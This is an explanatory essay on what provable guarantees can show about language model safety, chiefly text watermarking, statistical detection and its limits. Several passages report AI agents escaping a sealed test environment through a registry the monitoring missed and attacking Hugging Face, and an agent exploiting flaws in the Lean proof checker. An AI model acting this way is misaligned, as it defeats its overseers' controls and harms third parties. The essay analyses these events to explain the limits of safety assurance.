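# What provable guarantees can and cannot do for language model safety, and what is left to institutions

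## What is a provable guarantee, and what does it rest on?

A provable guarantee is a statement that some property holds, always or with a stated probability, together with a proof that derives it from stated assumptions. Cryptographers and engineers who verify operating systems have worked with such guarantees for decades. More recently, researchers have found them for some properties of large language models, though a developer cannot prove that its model will never help anyone commit a crime. A developer can watermark its model's text by planting a statistical pattern in the choice of words, detectable with a key, and can prove a bound on how often the detector will flag text that a human wrote. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) gives proofs of correct detection for one such scheme.

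More effort on preventing crime would not by itself change that. A proof needs an exact description of an object and an exact statement of the property to be proved. When the object is a language model, describing it exactly is far easier than stating the property exactly.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, written *x*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>, it computes a probability *p*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>) for every token in its vocabulary. The software then samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it samples a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives the example of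 a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" (*How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely to come next, "sugary" is not, and the software uses a random number to choose the word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18.

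A fixed language model is a function that gives every possible answer to a given prompt a definite probability, so mathematicians can prove things about how tokens are sampled, much as they can about dice. But the function does not label the answers that would help a criminal.

The numbers inside the function, its weights, come from training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. In post-training, they reward the answers they want and penalise the ones they don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand. A language model therefore has no hand-written code about crime that a proof could refer to.

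The public uses systems that contain more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Such a system may also have a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Developers also build agents, which are models with tools and extra software that let them plan and act over many steps. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes layers of sandboxing, blocking and monitoring around its models in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Users can type whatever they like into these systems. A statement can therefore be true of the model and false of the system (a web tool may fetch text that the model would never have written), or the other way round.

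### The five parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee has five parts: the property guaranteed, the object it applies to, the assumptions, the threat model (what an adversary knows and can do) and the permitted probability of failure. A bank card illustrates all five.

Suppose a thief steals a card with a four-digit PIN, and the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong tries. The thief then gets past the PIN check with probability at most 3 in 10,000, or 0.03 percent, which is the permitted probability of failure. The property is that the wrong person does not pass. The object is only the PIN check, so the guarantee does not rule out the thief tapping the card in a shop. The assumptions are that the bank drew the PIN at random, so that all 10,000 codes are equally likely, and that the machine counts the tries correctly. In the threat model, the thief holds the card and understands the machine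 but has never watched the owner type the PIN. The proof is that three different guesses cover three of the 10,000 equally likely codes.

If the owner changes the PIN to a birthday, a thief who suspects this has about 3 chances in 365 of getting in, roughly 27 times the proved figure. A thief who watches the owner enter the PIN gets in every time. In both cases the proof is still correct but no longer applies, and the bank cannot tell this from the mathematics.

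Guarantees for language models have the same weak points. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, pointed out that the threat model in earlier proofs that a watermark survives editing left out users who query the model more than once, which even harmless users do. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks a bound on harmful output for a single prompt and a fixed output length. It assumes that an "oracle" can label each response as harmful or harmless, which leaves the hard question of what counts as harm to the oracle. In practice the oracle may be another language model or a team of human moderators.

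This is also where "never helps with a crime" comes apart. The event in a watermark guarantee is one that a program can recognise, namely that the detector raised a flag. Helping with a crime has no comparable definition, the object is a whole system with its users, the adversary may type anything, and the permitted probability of failure is zero. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering models away from unsafe answers, is frank that the method has no worst-case guarantee, because one would require a perfect classifier for all possible prompts and outputs. (For a broad class of rules no perfect filter exists at all, as Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*.)

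### Guarantees, measurements and assurances

A measurement is a score on a sample, and an assurance, in the everyday sense, is someone's word. One claim can be backed by a guarantee, a measurement and an assurance. For example, the claim that watermarking does not affect text quality has all three. The guarantee is a proof by Dathathri and colleagues that in one configuration of Google DeepMind's watermark, each possible next token keeps, on average over the random seed, exactly the probability it had before. They also assessed user feedback on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini and found that quality had not dropped, which is a measurement. When Anthropic adopted a version of the method for Claude, it told customers that the watermark had no practical impact on quality and that internal tests had shown none, which is an assurance to customers who cannot see those tests.

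The proof and the Gemini experiment cover different things, so ranking them is not enough. The proof applies to any prompt, but it concerns averages over seeds and does not establish whether readers are content. The Gemini experiment gives direct evidence about readers, though only those who used that product at that time.

Most of what we know about the safety of language models comes from measurement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real use, partly because test questions may have leaked into the training data. A deeper problem would remain even with perfect tests. The claim that a system has no exploit covers every possible input, so a single working exploit disproves it, but passing a finite list of tests does not prove it unless the list is known to be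 complete. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, illustrate this with a breach in July 2026, when agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model left their sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

An assurance is only as good as the reasons behind it, and developers tend to give few reasons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety plans of 12 AI companies. Ten of the 12 scored 10 percent or less on stating the assumptions that their measures against loss of control need in order to work.

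A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. It falls between a bare assurance and a proof. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the claims in a safety case have to be conditional, such as that a new version is at least as safe as the old one on certain misuse benchmarks. A safety case can include a guarantee as one of its steps, but that does not make the whole argument a guarantee.

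### What different proofs assume

Statistical proofs assume something about how the data was produced, for instance that someone drew a sample at random, chose a key independently of the text, or picked the PIN at random. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn that such assumptions are often easy to write down but difficult to satisfy or verify.

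Cryptographic proofs usually assume that some computation is too hard for any adversary with realistic resources. The typical proof is a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe to be intractable. The conclusion is only as strong as that belief, and it may not hold against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Hardness can also help attackers. *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, a doctoral dissertation at UC Berkeley, uses cryptography both to build watermarks with proved properties and to show that a user can hide a malicious request in a form that a lightweight filter cannot feasibly detect.

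A logical proof covers every case, with no probability of failure. It can do this even when there are infinitely many cases, without checking them one by one. For example, a chess bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, however long the game, because every diagonal move leads to a square of the same colour. Proofs that a program is safe commonly show that some property holds at the start, that no step destroys it, and that nothing bad can happen while it holds.

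Even so, Kang and Kim list four conditions that such a proof depends on but cannot establish. The program that checks the proof must accept only valid proofs. The underlying mathematical theory must be consistent. The formal definition of "safe" must capture what people mean by safe. The mathematical description must match the running system. Few people worry about the consistency of mathematics, but flaws in the checker are a practical concern. Recent releases of Lean, a widely used program for checking proofs, fixed several flaws in its core, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to derive a falsehood in two separate ways. Adversaries look for places where the running system differs from its mathematical description. In July the agents got out through a software registry, a path that the monitoring did not cover.

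*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) argues against any scale that ranks logical guarantees above statistical ones, because a logical guarantee of a narrow property is not stronger than a statistical guarantee of a broad one. For example, a proof that a dosing program never divides by zero is of little use to someone who wants to know how often it gives the wrong dose.

### False positives and power

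Many of the guarantees available for language models concern tests that check, for example, whether a text is watermarked or whether a model trained on a particular benchmark. The vocabulary comes from statistics, and a coin-flip example is enough to explain it.

A gambler suspects that a coin favours heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The gambler decides in advance to toss it ten times and to call it biased if it lands heads nine or more times. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 equally likely sequences, of which ten have exactly nine heads and one has ten. The false positive rate, which is the chance of calling a fair coin biased, is therefore 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1 percent.

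The p-value of a result is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis and every other assumption are true. For eight heads the p-value is 56/1,024, about 5.5 percent, and the alarm does not sound. Power is the probability that the alarm sounds when the null hypothesis is false. Against a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time, the gambler's test has a power of only 38 percent. More data can improve both the false positive rate and the power. With 20 tosses and an alarm at 16 heads, the false positive rate drops to 0.6 percent and the power rises to 63 percent.

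The gambler could work out the false positive rate knowing only how a fair coin behaves. Power depends on how crooked the coin is, which the gambler doesn't know. For the same reason, a bound on false positives is often easier to prove than a bound on power. But a bound on false positives alone is easy to achieve, since an alarm that never sounds has a false positive rate of zero.

People often misread these numbers. Greenland and colleagues list 25 misinterpretations, including the belief that a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A false positive rate of 1.1 percent means that the test flags 1.1 percent of fair coins, not that 1.1 percent of its alarms are false. If 100 coins in 1,000 are crooked in the way described, the ten-toss test yields about 38 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so roughly one alarm in five is wrong. If only 10 are crooked, nearly three quarters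 of the alarms are wrong, even though the test and its guarantee are the same. A university that punishes students based on a detector therefore needs to know how common cheating is, which the proof does not establish.

The number also depends on honest conduct. A gambler who runs ten rounds of ten tosses and reports only the best round will wrongly call a fair coin biased about 10 percent of the time.

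Someone has to choose the cut-off, because no theorem determines it. In medical research, the convention is to accept a 5 percent chance of a false positive and a 20 percent chance of missing a real effect, according to *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*.

People also have to write down the property to be guaranteed, check that the assumptions hold on the running system, deal with adversaries that the threat model left out, and decide how much failure to permit. Amer and colleagues would add that someone must be in a position to respond when others challenge the assumptions. If lawmakers, regulators, courts and developers don't do this work, no one will. The questions for language models are which safety properties can be guaranteed in this form at all, and who must do the rest.

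## What can a watermark prove about where a text came from?

Watermarks are well suited to proof because the developer plants the pattern that the detector later looks for. The detector checks for a link between the words of a text and a random key. Someone who has never seen the key, or any text made with it, can match it only by luck, with a probability that one can calculate. By contrast, when software guesses from style whether a machine wrote a text, its false positive rate depends on how people write. Dathathri and colleagues point out that this rate may be higher for some groups, such as non-native speakers.

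In the university lecture *Watermarking GenAI (Part 2)*, Wang (2025) divides a watermarking scheme into two programs. One takes a model and returns a watermarked version and a key. The other takes a key and a text and reports whether it detects the watermark. In the best-known schemes, the first program changes only how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

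### Counting green tokens

The green list, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, is the easiest scheme to follow. Before choosing a token, the software runs the preceding token or tokens through a hash function, which scrambles its input into a number that looks random. That number determines which half of the vocabulary is green and which is red, so the split changes with the context. The software then adds a bonus, delta, to the model's raw score for every green token before converting the scores into probabilities. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the research group blog BLOPIG, calls the method blunt but easy to reason about.

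A delta of 2 multiplies the weight of every green token by about 7.4. If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and the model gave each of them 50 percent, "overcast" now has 88 percent. If the model is instead 99.9 percent sure of a red word and every alternative is green, the bonus lowers that word only to 99.3 percent. The pattern therefore builds up where the model has more than one likely next word. Entropy measures how much choice the model has, in bits. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, and the near-certain case has about 0.01.

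The detector can rebuild the split at each position and count the green tokens. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, it should find about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. If it finds 130, that is 30 more than expected, so *z* = 30/7.1 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations. About one in 100,000 unmarked texts would have a count that high by chance.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the text's length. If the share of green tokens stays at 65 percent, *z* grows as 0.3 times the square root of the number of tokens. With 26 green tokens out of 40, *z* is only 1.9 and the p-value is about 3 percent, which is far too weak as evidence to accuse anyone.

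The calculation also assumes that 200 tokens are 200 separate coin flips, which is false for song lyrics and legal boilerplate. Suppose every pair of neighbouring tokens in the text occurs exactly twice. The detector then has only 100 separate coin flips, each counted twice. If 65 of those 100 are green, *z* is 3 and the p-value is about 1 in 740. A detector that ignored the repetition would report a p-value more than a hundred times too small. Counting each distinct pair only once avoids this error.

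The green list changes the model's probabilities, and a large delta makes the text worse whichever detector is used.

### Keeping every probability the same

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022) had already outlined a way to avoid that cost. Aaronson was then on leave to work at OpenAI, where the engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype.

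At each step the software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers look like independent random draws to anyone without the key. The software then picks the token with the largest *r*<sup>1/*p*</sup>, where *p* is the model's probability for that token. For example, if "overcast" has probability 0.6 and an *r* of 0.30, it scores 0.30<sup>1/0.6</sup> ≈ 0.13. If "grey" has probability 0.4 and an *r* of 0.80, it scores 0.80<sup>1/0.4</sup> ≈ 0.57, so the software picks "grey" over "overcast". The exponent makes unlikely tokens harder to pick. A token with probability 0.01 has its *r* raised to the hundredth power, so it needs an *r* very close to 1 to be chosen.

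With this handicap, each token wins with exactly the probability the model gave it. If token *i* has probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and draws the number *r*, it beats a rival *j* when the rival's number is below *r*<sup>*p*<sub>j</sub>/*p*<sub>i</sub></sup>. The rival's number is uniform between 0 and 1, so this happens with probability *r*<sup>*p*<sub>j</sub>/*p*<sub>i</sub></sup>. The chance of beating every rival is the product of these terms, so their exponents add. Because the rivals' probabilities sum to 1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>, the product is *r*<sup>1/*p*<sub>i</sub> − 1</sup>, and averaging it over all values of *r* from 0 to 1 gives *p*<sub>i</sub>. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) gives the same calculation for an equivalent rule that ranks tokens by log(*r*)/*p*.

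The detector recomputes the *r* of each token in a text. In unmarked text, *r* averages 0.5. In marked text it tends to be higher, and the same formula gives an average of 1/(1 + *p*) for a token to which the model gave probability *p*. That average is 0.91 when *p* is 0.1, 0.67 when *p* is 0.5, and barely above 0.5 when *p* is 0.99. Aaronson proved an upper bound on how many tokens a detector needs, given the average entropy, and found that a few hundred tokens gave the prototype a reasonable signal.

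Ma also deals with the temptation, familiar from the ten-round gambler, to read a text token by token and stop when the evidence looks strongest. The remedy is to treat the evidence as a bet with a starting stake of 1. When the model has two equally likely tokens, the number *r* has density 2*r* if the text is marked and density 1 if it is not, so each token multiplies the stake by 2*r*. An *r* of 0.9 turns 1 into 1.8, and an *r* of 0.2 turns it into 0.4. On unmarked text the bet is fair, so the stake has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. An inspector who raises the alarm at 100 therefore has a false positive rate of at most 1 percent, wherever the inspector stops. The guarantee holds even if the inspector misjudges the watermark's strength, though the test is then less likely to detect marked text. It does not hold if contexts repeat or the random function is faulty, because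 unmarked text then no longer behaves as the proof assumes.

Repetition also causes problems when the model generates text. The key and the context determine the pseudorandom numbers used to choose words, so the same question always gets the same answer. A repeated phrase within one answer can also bring back the same numbers, and the text may then loop.

### The tournament behind Gemini's and Claude's watermarks

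Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the watermark in Gemini, puts some randomness back into the choice of each token. The software hashes the last four tokens together with the key to get a seed. The seed determines a series of functions, *g*<sub>1</sub>, *g*<sub>2</sub> and so on, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The software then draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, allowing duplicates, and pairs them at random. In the first round, the candidate in each pair with the higher *g*<sub>1</sub> score advances, and a coin flip settles ties. The winners are paired in a second round under *g*<sub>2</sub>, and the rounds continue until one candidate is left, which becomes the next token. Three rounds require eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would require more than a billion, but the software can calculate each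 token's chance of winning directly without drawing them all.

The model's probabilities are preserved because both candidates in a pair come from the same distribution and the functions, on average, give neither an advantage. The winner of a match is therefore distributed like a single draw. This fails with three candidates per match. Suppose they are "overcast", "overcast" and "grey". A fair pick gives "overcast" two times in three, or 67 percent. But the functions score words, so both copies of "overcast" get the same score. "Overcast" wins outright a quarter of the time, "grey" wins outright a quarter of the time, and in the remaining half they tie and "overcast" wins two times in three. "Overcast" therefore wins 7/12 of the time, or 58 percent. DeepMind offers a setting with more than two candidates per match for users who want a stronger watermark and can accept some loss of quality.

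The software detects the mark by averaging the scores of a text's tokens over all rounds. When the two candidates in a match differ, the winner has a score of 1 75% of the time, compared with 50% for unmarked text. When both candidates are the same token, the match adds no evidence of the mark. Later rounds add less evidence than early ones because each round reduces the remaining entropy.

SynthID-Text skips the watermark whenever the last four tokens have already served as a seed in the same answer. Dathathri and colleagues prove that, with this rule, any whole answer has the same probability as it would without the watermark, averaged over keys. The proof covers one answer at a time, and several answers to the same question still resemble one another more than they otherwise would. Preventing that requires keeping track of the seeds used in earlier answers, which makes detection harder.

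In the Gemini experiment, Google sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01 percent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02 percent lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the average user noticed nothing. It is weaker evidence about demanding uses, because thumbs ratings are crude and only some users give them. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from a smaller model, Gemma 7B, to 3,000 questions. They judged five aspects of quality, including correctness, and had no significant preference. The watermark increased this model's time per token by 0.57 percent.

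Dathathri and colleagues measured detection separately, usually by fixing the false positive rate at 1 percent and measuring power, which rose with the length of the text. They also built a detector that can return no verdict. It can reach 95 percent power with 1 percent false positives, but only on the texts it classifies.

Anthropic, which adopted its version of SynthID-Text to comply with EU law, acknowledges that Claude's watermark works poorly on short passages and on facts. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica", so the watermark cannot influence the choice. Code carries less of the watermark than prose, though comments may carry some. If Claude corrects only the grammar of someone's essay, only those few corrections can carry the watermark, whereas a translation by Claude carries it throughout because Claude chose every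 word.

Software can also fall short of the watermarking scheme it implements. In theory, SynthID-Text works with any sampling settings that leave the model some choice of words. But Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes the default settings for how randomly the model picks words.

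### Five properties and their adversaries

Researchers want several things from a watermark at once, and the adversary differs from one to the next.

| Property | What must hold | What the adversary has in the usual definition |
|---|---|---|
| Low false positive rate | The detector almost never flags text that did not come from the model | Nothing that depends on the key |
| Unchanged output distribution | Averaged over keys, each token, answer or series of answers keeps its probability | No adversary; this is a statement about averages |
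| Undetectability | No efficient program can tell the watermarked model from the original | As many questions to the model as it has time for, but no key |
| Robustness | The detector still flags text that is close to a marked answer | Often questions to the model, sometimes the detector as well |
| Unforgeability | Everything the detector flags is close to an answer the model really gave | Questions to the model, and either use of the detector or the key that checks for the mark |

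"Close" needs a definition of its own, such as the share of positions at which two texts differ.

The false positive guarantee is the strongest in one way, because it typically holds even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, as Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) note of existing schemes in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*. It does not rely on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. It requires only that the developer draws the key at random and that the text does not depend on the key. The false positive rate then follows from the same kind of arithmetic that gave 1 in 100,000.

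But the guarantee covers only writers who have had no contact with the watermarked model. If a student reads an answer from Claude, keeps some of its phrases and rewrites the rest, the resulting text depends on the key and the proof no longer applies. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, call the usual definition too narrow because it is unrealistic to assume that users have had no contact with these models. Lin and colleagues add that even wholly human writing may come to correlate with the keys as watermarked text spreads. Nobody can tell from the proof how often this happens, and a school that relies on the 1 in 100,000 figure is assuming that its students have had no contact with the model, which is the assumption they are least likely to satisfy.

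Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir introduced undetectability because a watermark that leaves the distribution of a single answer unchanged can still be noticeable across several answers. Aaronson's scheme preserves every token's probability, but a user who asks the same question twice and gets the same poem both times can tell that something is going on. With an undetectable scheme, the user could keep asking for as long as any realistic computer could run and still not notice the watermark, so it cannot lower quality in any way that an efficient test could detect. Their cryptographic guarantee assumes that one-way functions exist, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. However, their scheme was not robust to substantial editing.

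### Codes that look like noise

A robust watermark needs redundancy, just as a speaker on a bad telephone line might say each word three times. Error-correcting codes add redundancy more cleverly, but redundancy creates patterns, and an undetectable watermark can't have visible ones. Pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024, allow a watermark to be both robust and undetectable. Their codewords look like coin flips to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after many of the bits have changed. The software then uses these bits instead of random numbers to choose words.

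The first such code hid its pattern in small secret groups of bits. In a codeword, each group contains an even number of ones more often than it would by chance, and a detector that knows the groups can check for this. The groups have to be small for the pattern to survive editing. If editing flips each bit with probability 10 percent, a group of 10 bits that started out even is still even about 55 percent of the time, which a detector can pick up over many groups. For a group of 100 bits, the excess over one half is about one in ten billion. But an adversary can search for small groups. The search takes longer than any polynomial in the length of the code, but far less time than cryptographers would want.

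Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, remove that weakness and two others, if a new conjecture holds. Their watermark is undetectable and survives substitutions, insertions and deletions, even when the editor knows the detection key and has unlimited computing power. It also works at the entropy of real text, which they note is only about one bit per word. The earlier scheme that tolerated arbitrary edits needed more.

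There are two reasons for caution. First, the guarantee rests on a recent conjecture that certain shuffled and noisy codewords look random. Christ and colleagues show that it follows from an older conjecture and that some simple kinds of program cannot refute it, which supports the conjecture but does not prove it. Some such assumption may be hard to avoid, since two other groups have shown that standard methods cannot build pseudorandom codes from many of the usual cryptographic tools. Second, the theorem tolerates much less editing when the text has low entropy. The tolerated share of edits shrinks roughly as the seventh power of the entropy per token, so halving the entropy divides that share by about 128. A practical detector may do far better than its theorem guarantees, but the evidence for that would come from measurement rather than proof.

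The robustness of the schemes in commercial use is simpler and can be estimated by hand. SynthID-Text computes each token's score from that token and the four before it. If an editor changes a tenth of the words at random, a position keeps its score only when all five tokens survive, which happens with probability 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 percent. A text that scored 4.2 standard deviations before editing would on average score about 2.5 afterward. A long document starts with a high enough score to remain detectable after that loss, but a paragraph doesn't.

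### Forgery and the ledger

A robust watermark survives small edits, including edits that change the meaning. Suppose a model writes "the vaccine is safe" in the middle of a long watermarked answer, and a user changes it to "the vaccine is not safe". The detector will still flag the text, as it should, and a reader may conclude that the model wrote the altered sentence. Digital signatures, which cryptographers use to prove who issued a document, avoid this because verification fails if even one character changes. But a watermark that did the same could no longer be detected after someone corrected a comma. Earlier unforgeable watermarks embedded signatures in text and lost their robustness for this reason.

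Lin and colleagues resolve the conflict by narrowing the definition of forgery. They count a text as forged only if the detector flags it and it is far from every answer the model gave. Their scheme writes the text in blocks. After each block, the software computes a short summary that lets a detector tell whether a later version of the block is close to the original. It signs the summary and hides both summary and signature in the words of the next block. To check a text, the detector extracts the hidden signature from each block and tests it against the previous block. To put the mark on a quite different text, an adversary would have to forge an ordinary digital signature or find two very different blocks whose summaries pass for close. The proof shows that success would break one of two standard cryptographic assumptions.

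The detector can also recover the original passage, apart from a small loss in length. A reader could then see that the model's version did not contain the word "not". Recovering the original seems more useful than any threshold for closeness, because people will disagree about how much editing makes a text someone else's.

So far the guarantee is narrow. It covers substitutions within blocks, but not an inserted word that shifts later text out of line with the blocks. The last block is not protected against forgery because no block follows it to carry its signature. Hiding signatures takes a lot of entropy and requires further assumptions. The version with a secret detection key assumes that a well-known problem about noisy equations is hard to solve, and the version with a public key treats a hash function as perfectly random.

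Song and Shahabi define what all these properties approximate, using a hypothetical ledger of every prompt and answer a provider's model has ever produced. The ledger and an explicit rule, such as "attribute a text if it shares a long enough passage with some answer", determine whether any given text counts as the provider's. A watermark is faithful if its detector gives the same result as the rule applied to the ledger, except in cases that no efficient adversary could find. A false positive is a text that the detector flags but the rule does not attribute to the provider, and a failure of robustness is a text that the rule attributes to the provider but the detector misses. Under the example rule, a detector is correct to flag a newspaper article that quotes a long enough passage from a chatbot, because the passage is in the ledger.

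Their contribution is mainly a standard for judging schemes. They show that a scheme can meet it for a toy model that outputs only fair coin flips, and they set out properties that no existing scheme had for real models. The ledger is an idealisation, though a provider could keep something like it. In 2022, Aaronson considered a database of all outputs and thought that high-stakes police cases might require one. But searching the database could reveal what other people had asked. It would also contain text that nobody should attribute to a model merely because the model once produced it, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

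### Limits that no scheme can pass

Every watermarking scheme has trouble with short and predictable text. Suppose a question has only *N* acceptable answers, and the detector flags any given text with probability at most *e* when the key is drawn at random. The model's answer is one of those *N* texts, so the detector flags it with probability at most *N* times *e*. With ten possible answers and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it detects the watermark at most 1 percent of the time. Reliable detection at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least about 100,000 possible answers, or about 17 bits of choice. At one bit per word, the minimum for any scheme is 17 words, and practical schemes need many more.

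*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how much editing a watermark can survive. The paper models the watermark as a string of symbols from an alphabet of size *q* and assumes an adversary who alters each symbol independently. No scheme in this model can both keep a low false positive rate and survive changes to more than a fraction 1 − 1/*q* of the symbols. The limit is one half for bits and three quarters for an alphabet of four symbols.

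A watermark cannot be reliably detected once about a fraction 1 − 1/*q* of the text's symbols have changed, where *q* is the number of possible symbols. Replacing every symbol with a random one changes about that many, because one replacement in *q* matches the original by chance. The result is random noise with no trace of the key, so a detector that flagged it would also flag other random strings. Tolerating more false positives hardly helps, since a detector that flags half of all random strings will still miss about half of the altered ones. The limit does not depend on any assumption about computing power, and Francati and colleagues show that it is tight by constructing codes that work at every rate just below it.

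The theorem applies to the encoded symbols, which need not be the words on the page, and how much its limit matters in practice depends on the medium. In an experiment with an image watermark built on a pseudorandom code, one routine edit changed about half of the hidden signs and erased the mark, while the picture looked the same. Removing a text watermark typically takes extensive edits that alter the content. The theorem might not apply to a scheme that placed its mark in the meaning of a text rather than in a string of symbols.

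Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove a broader result under stronger assumptions. They call a watermark strong if no adversary with realistic computing power can remove it without making the answer noticeably worse, and weak if it resists only some stated set of changes. They prove that strong watermarking is impossible, even when the detection key is secret, if the adversary can do two things. The first is to judge whether an answer is as good a response to the prompt as the original. The second is to make random changes that often preserve quality and that, over many repetitions, reach a broad range of the good answers reasonably fast. The attack works because a cheat can use any essay that would get the same grade, not just the original with its mark removed.

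The assumption about judging quality looks safe for ordinary prose. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model able to write a good answer can usually recognise one, and they expect this to hold more often as models improve. The assumption is least safe where quality shows only later, as with a contract that a court may have to interpret. The assumption about random changes is harder to check, because it concerns the whole space of good answers. A series of small, acceptable changes can plausibly turn any good essay on a set topic into any other. This may not be true of working programs and mathematical proofs, since a single wrong symbol can ruin them. That gives developers limited reassurance, because such texts often leave little room for a watermark anyway.

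Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on three published schemes, using Llama 2 7B and news-style text. The method lowered average detection scores from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations to between 0.7 and 1.6, too low for an alarm even at a 5 percent false positive rate. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no strong preference, GPT-4 rated the altered texts about 0.08 below the originals. These averages cover only the texts on which removal succeeded, and the ratings come from GPT-4 rather than human readers. The experiment shows that the assumptions were close enough to true for short news passages in 2023, but it does not show whether they hold for long or specialised texts.

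This result is consistent with the robustness proofs, because Christ and colleagues prove that a watermark survives a limited number of edits, whereas the adversary of Zhang and colleagues can keep editing until the text is a different one. Aaronson had conceded a year earlier that the prototype could not detect text that another AI had paraphrased. A weak watermark can still deter casual cheating, trace text that people copy unchanged, and help a developer keep its own model's output out of its training data.

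### Models that anyone can download

Green lists, Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text all add the watermark through the sampling software, so they work as long as the developer runs that software on its own servers. Aaronson said his scheme relied crucially on OpenAI's control of its servers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model with any software they like and leave out the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, SynthID-Text.

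The alternative is to put the mark into the weights, as Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) do in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*. They alter the weights slightly so that the published model's text carries the mark even under ordinary sampling. They prove that an adversary who holds the weights, but whose knowledge is limited in certain ways, cannot remove the mark without spoiling the text.

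That restriction is a strong assumption to make about the public. An adversary who has an unmarked copy of the same model, or a comparable unmarked model, can use it and have no watermark to remove. Watermarking open weights also weakens the guarantees about output quality. On its own servers, a developer can hide the mark in the random numbers used for sampling and leave the model's probabilities unchanged. With open weights, the user supplies the random numbers, so the mark has to be in the probabilities, and the published model cannot have exactly the same output distribution as the original.

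### What a detection shows

When a detector finds Claude's watermark in a text, and the assumptions hold, Claude probably produced or processed some of that text. Anthropic itself claims no more than this. The detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. For example, if a scientist writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the English version will be fully watermarked even though all the ideas are the scientist's. The watermark also contains no information about the user who requested the text, and someone may have changed or excerpted the text since. The watermark may even be forged, since Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks such as SynthID-Text are vulnerable to spoofing, in which someone adds the watermark to text that the model did not write.

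Detecting a watermark does not show whether a text is true, because the detection scores are calculated from the key and the sequence of tokens.

A negative result proves even less, because the detector cannot distinguish human writing from model text without a detectable watermark. The text may be too short or too heavily edited, or it may come from an older model without the watermark or from another company's model with a different key or no watermark.

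## Can an outsider prove that a model was trained on particular data?

Benchmark makers and copyright holders want to know whether certain texts were in a model's training data, which developers seldom publish. A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers, and a model that trained on them gets a score that overstates its ability. An author or newspaper that sues a developer needs evidence that will persuade a judge, and the judge should ask about its false positive rate, which is how often the same evidence would point to a developer who never used the work.

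### What contamination does to a score

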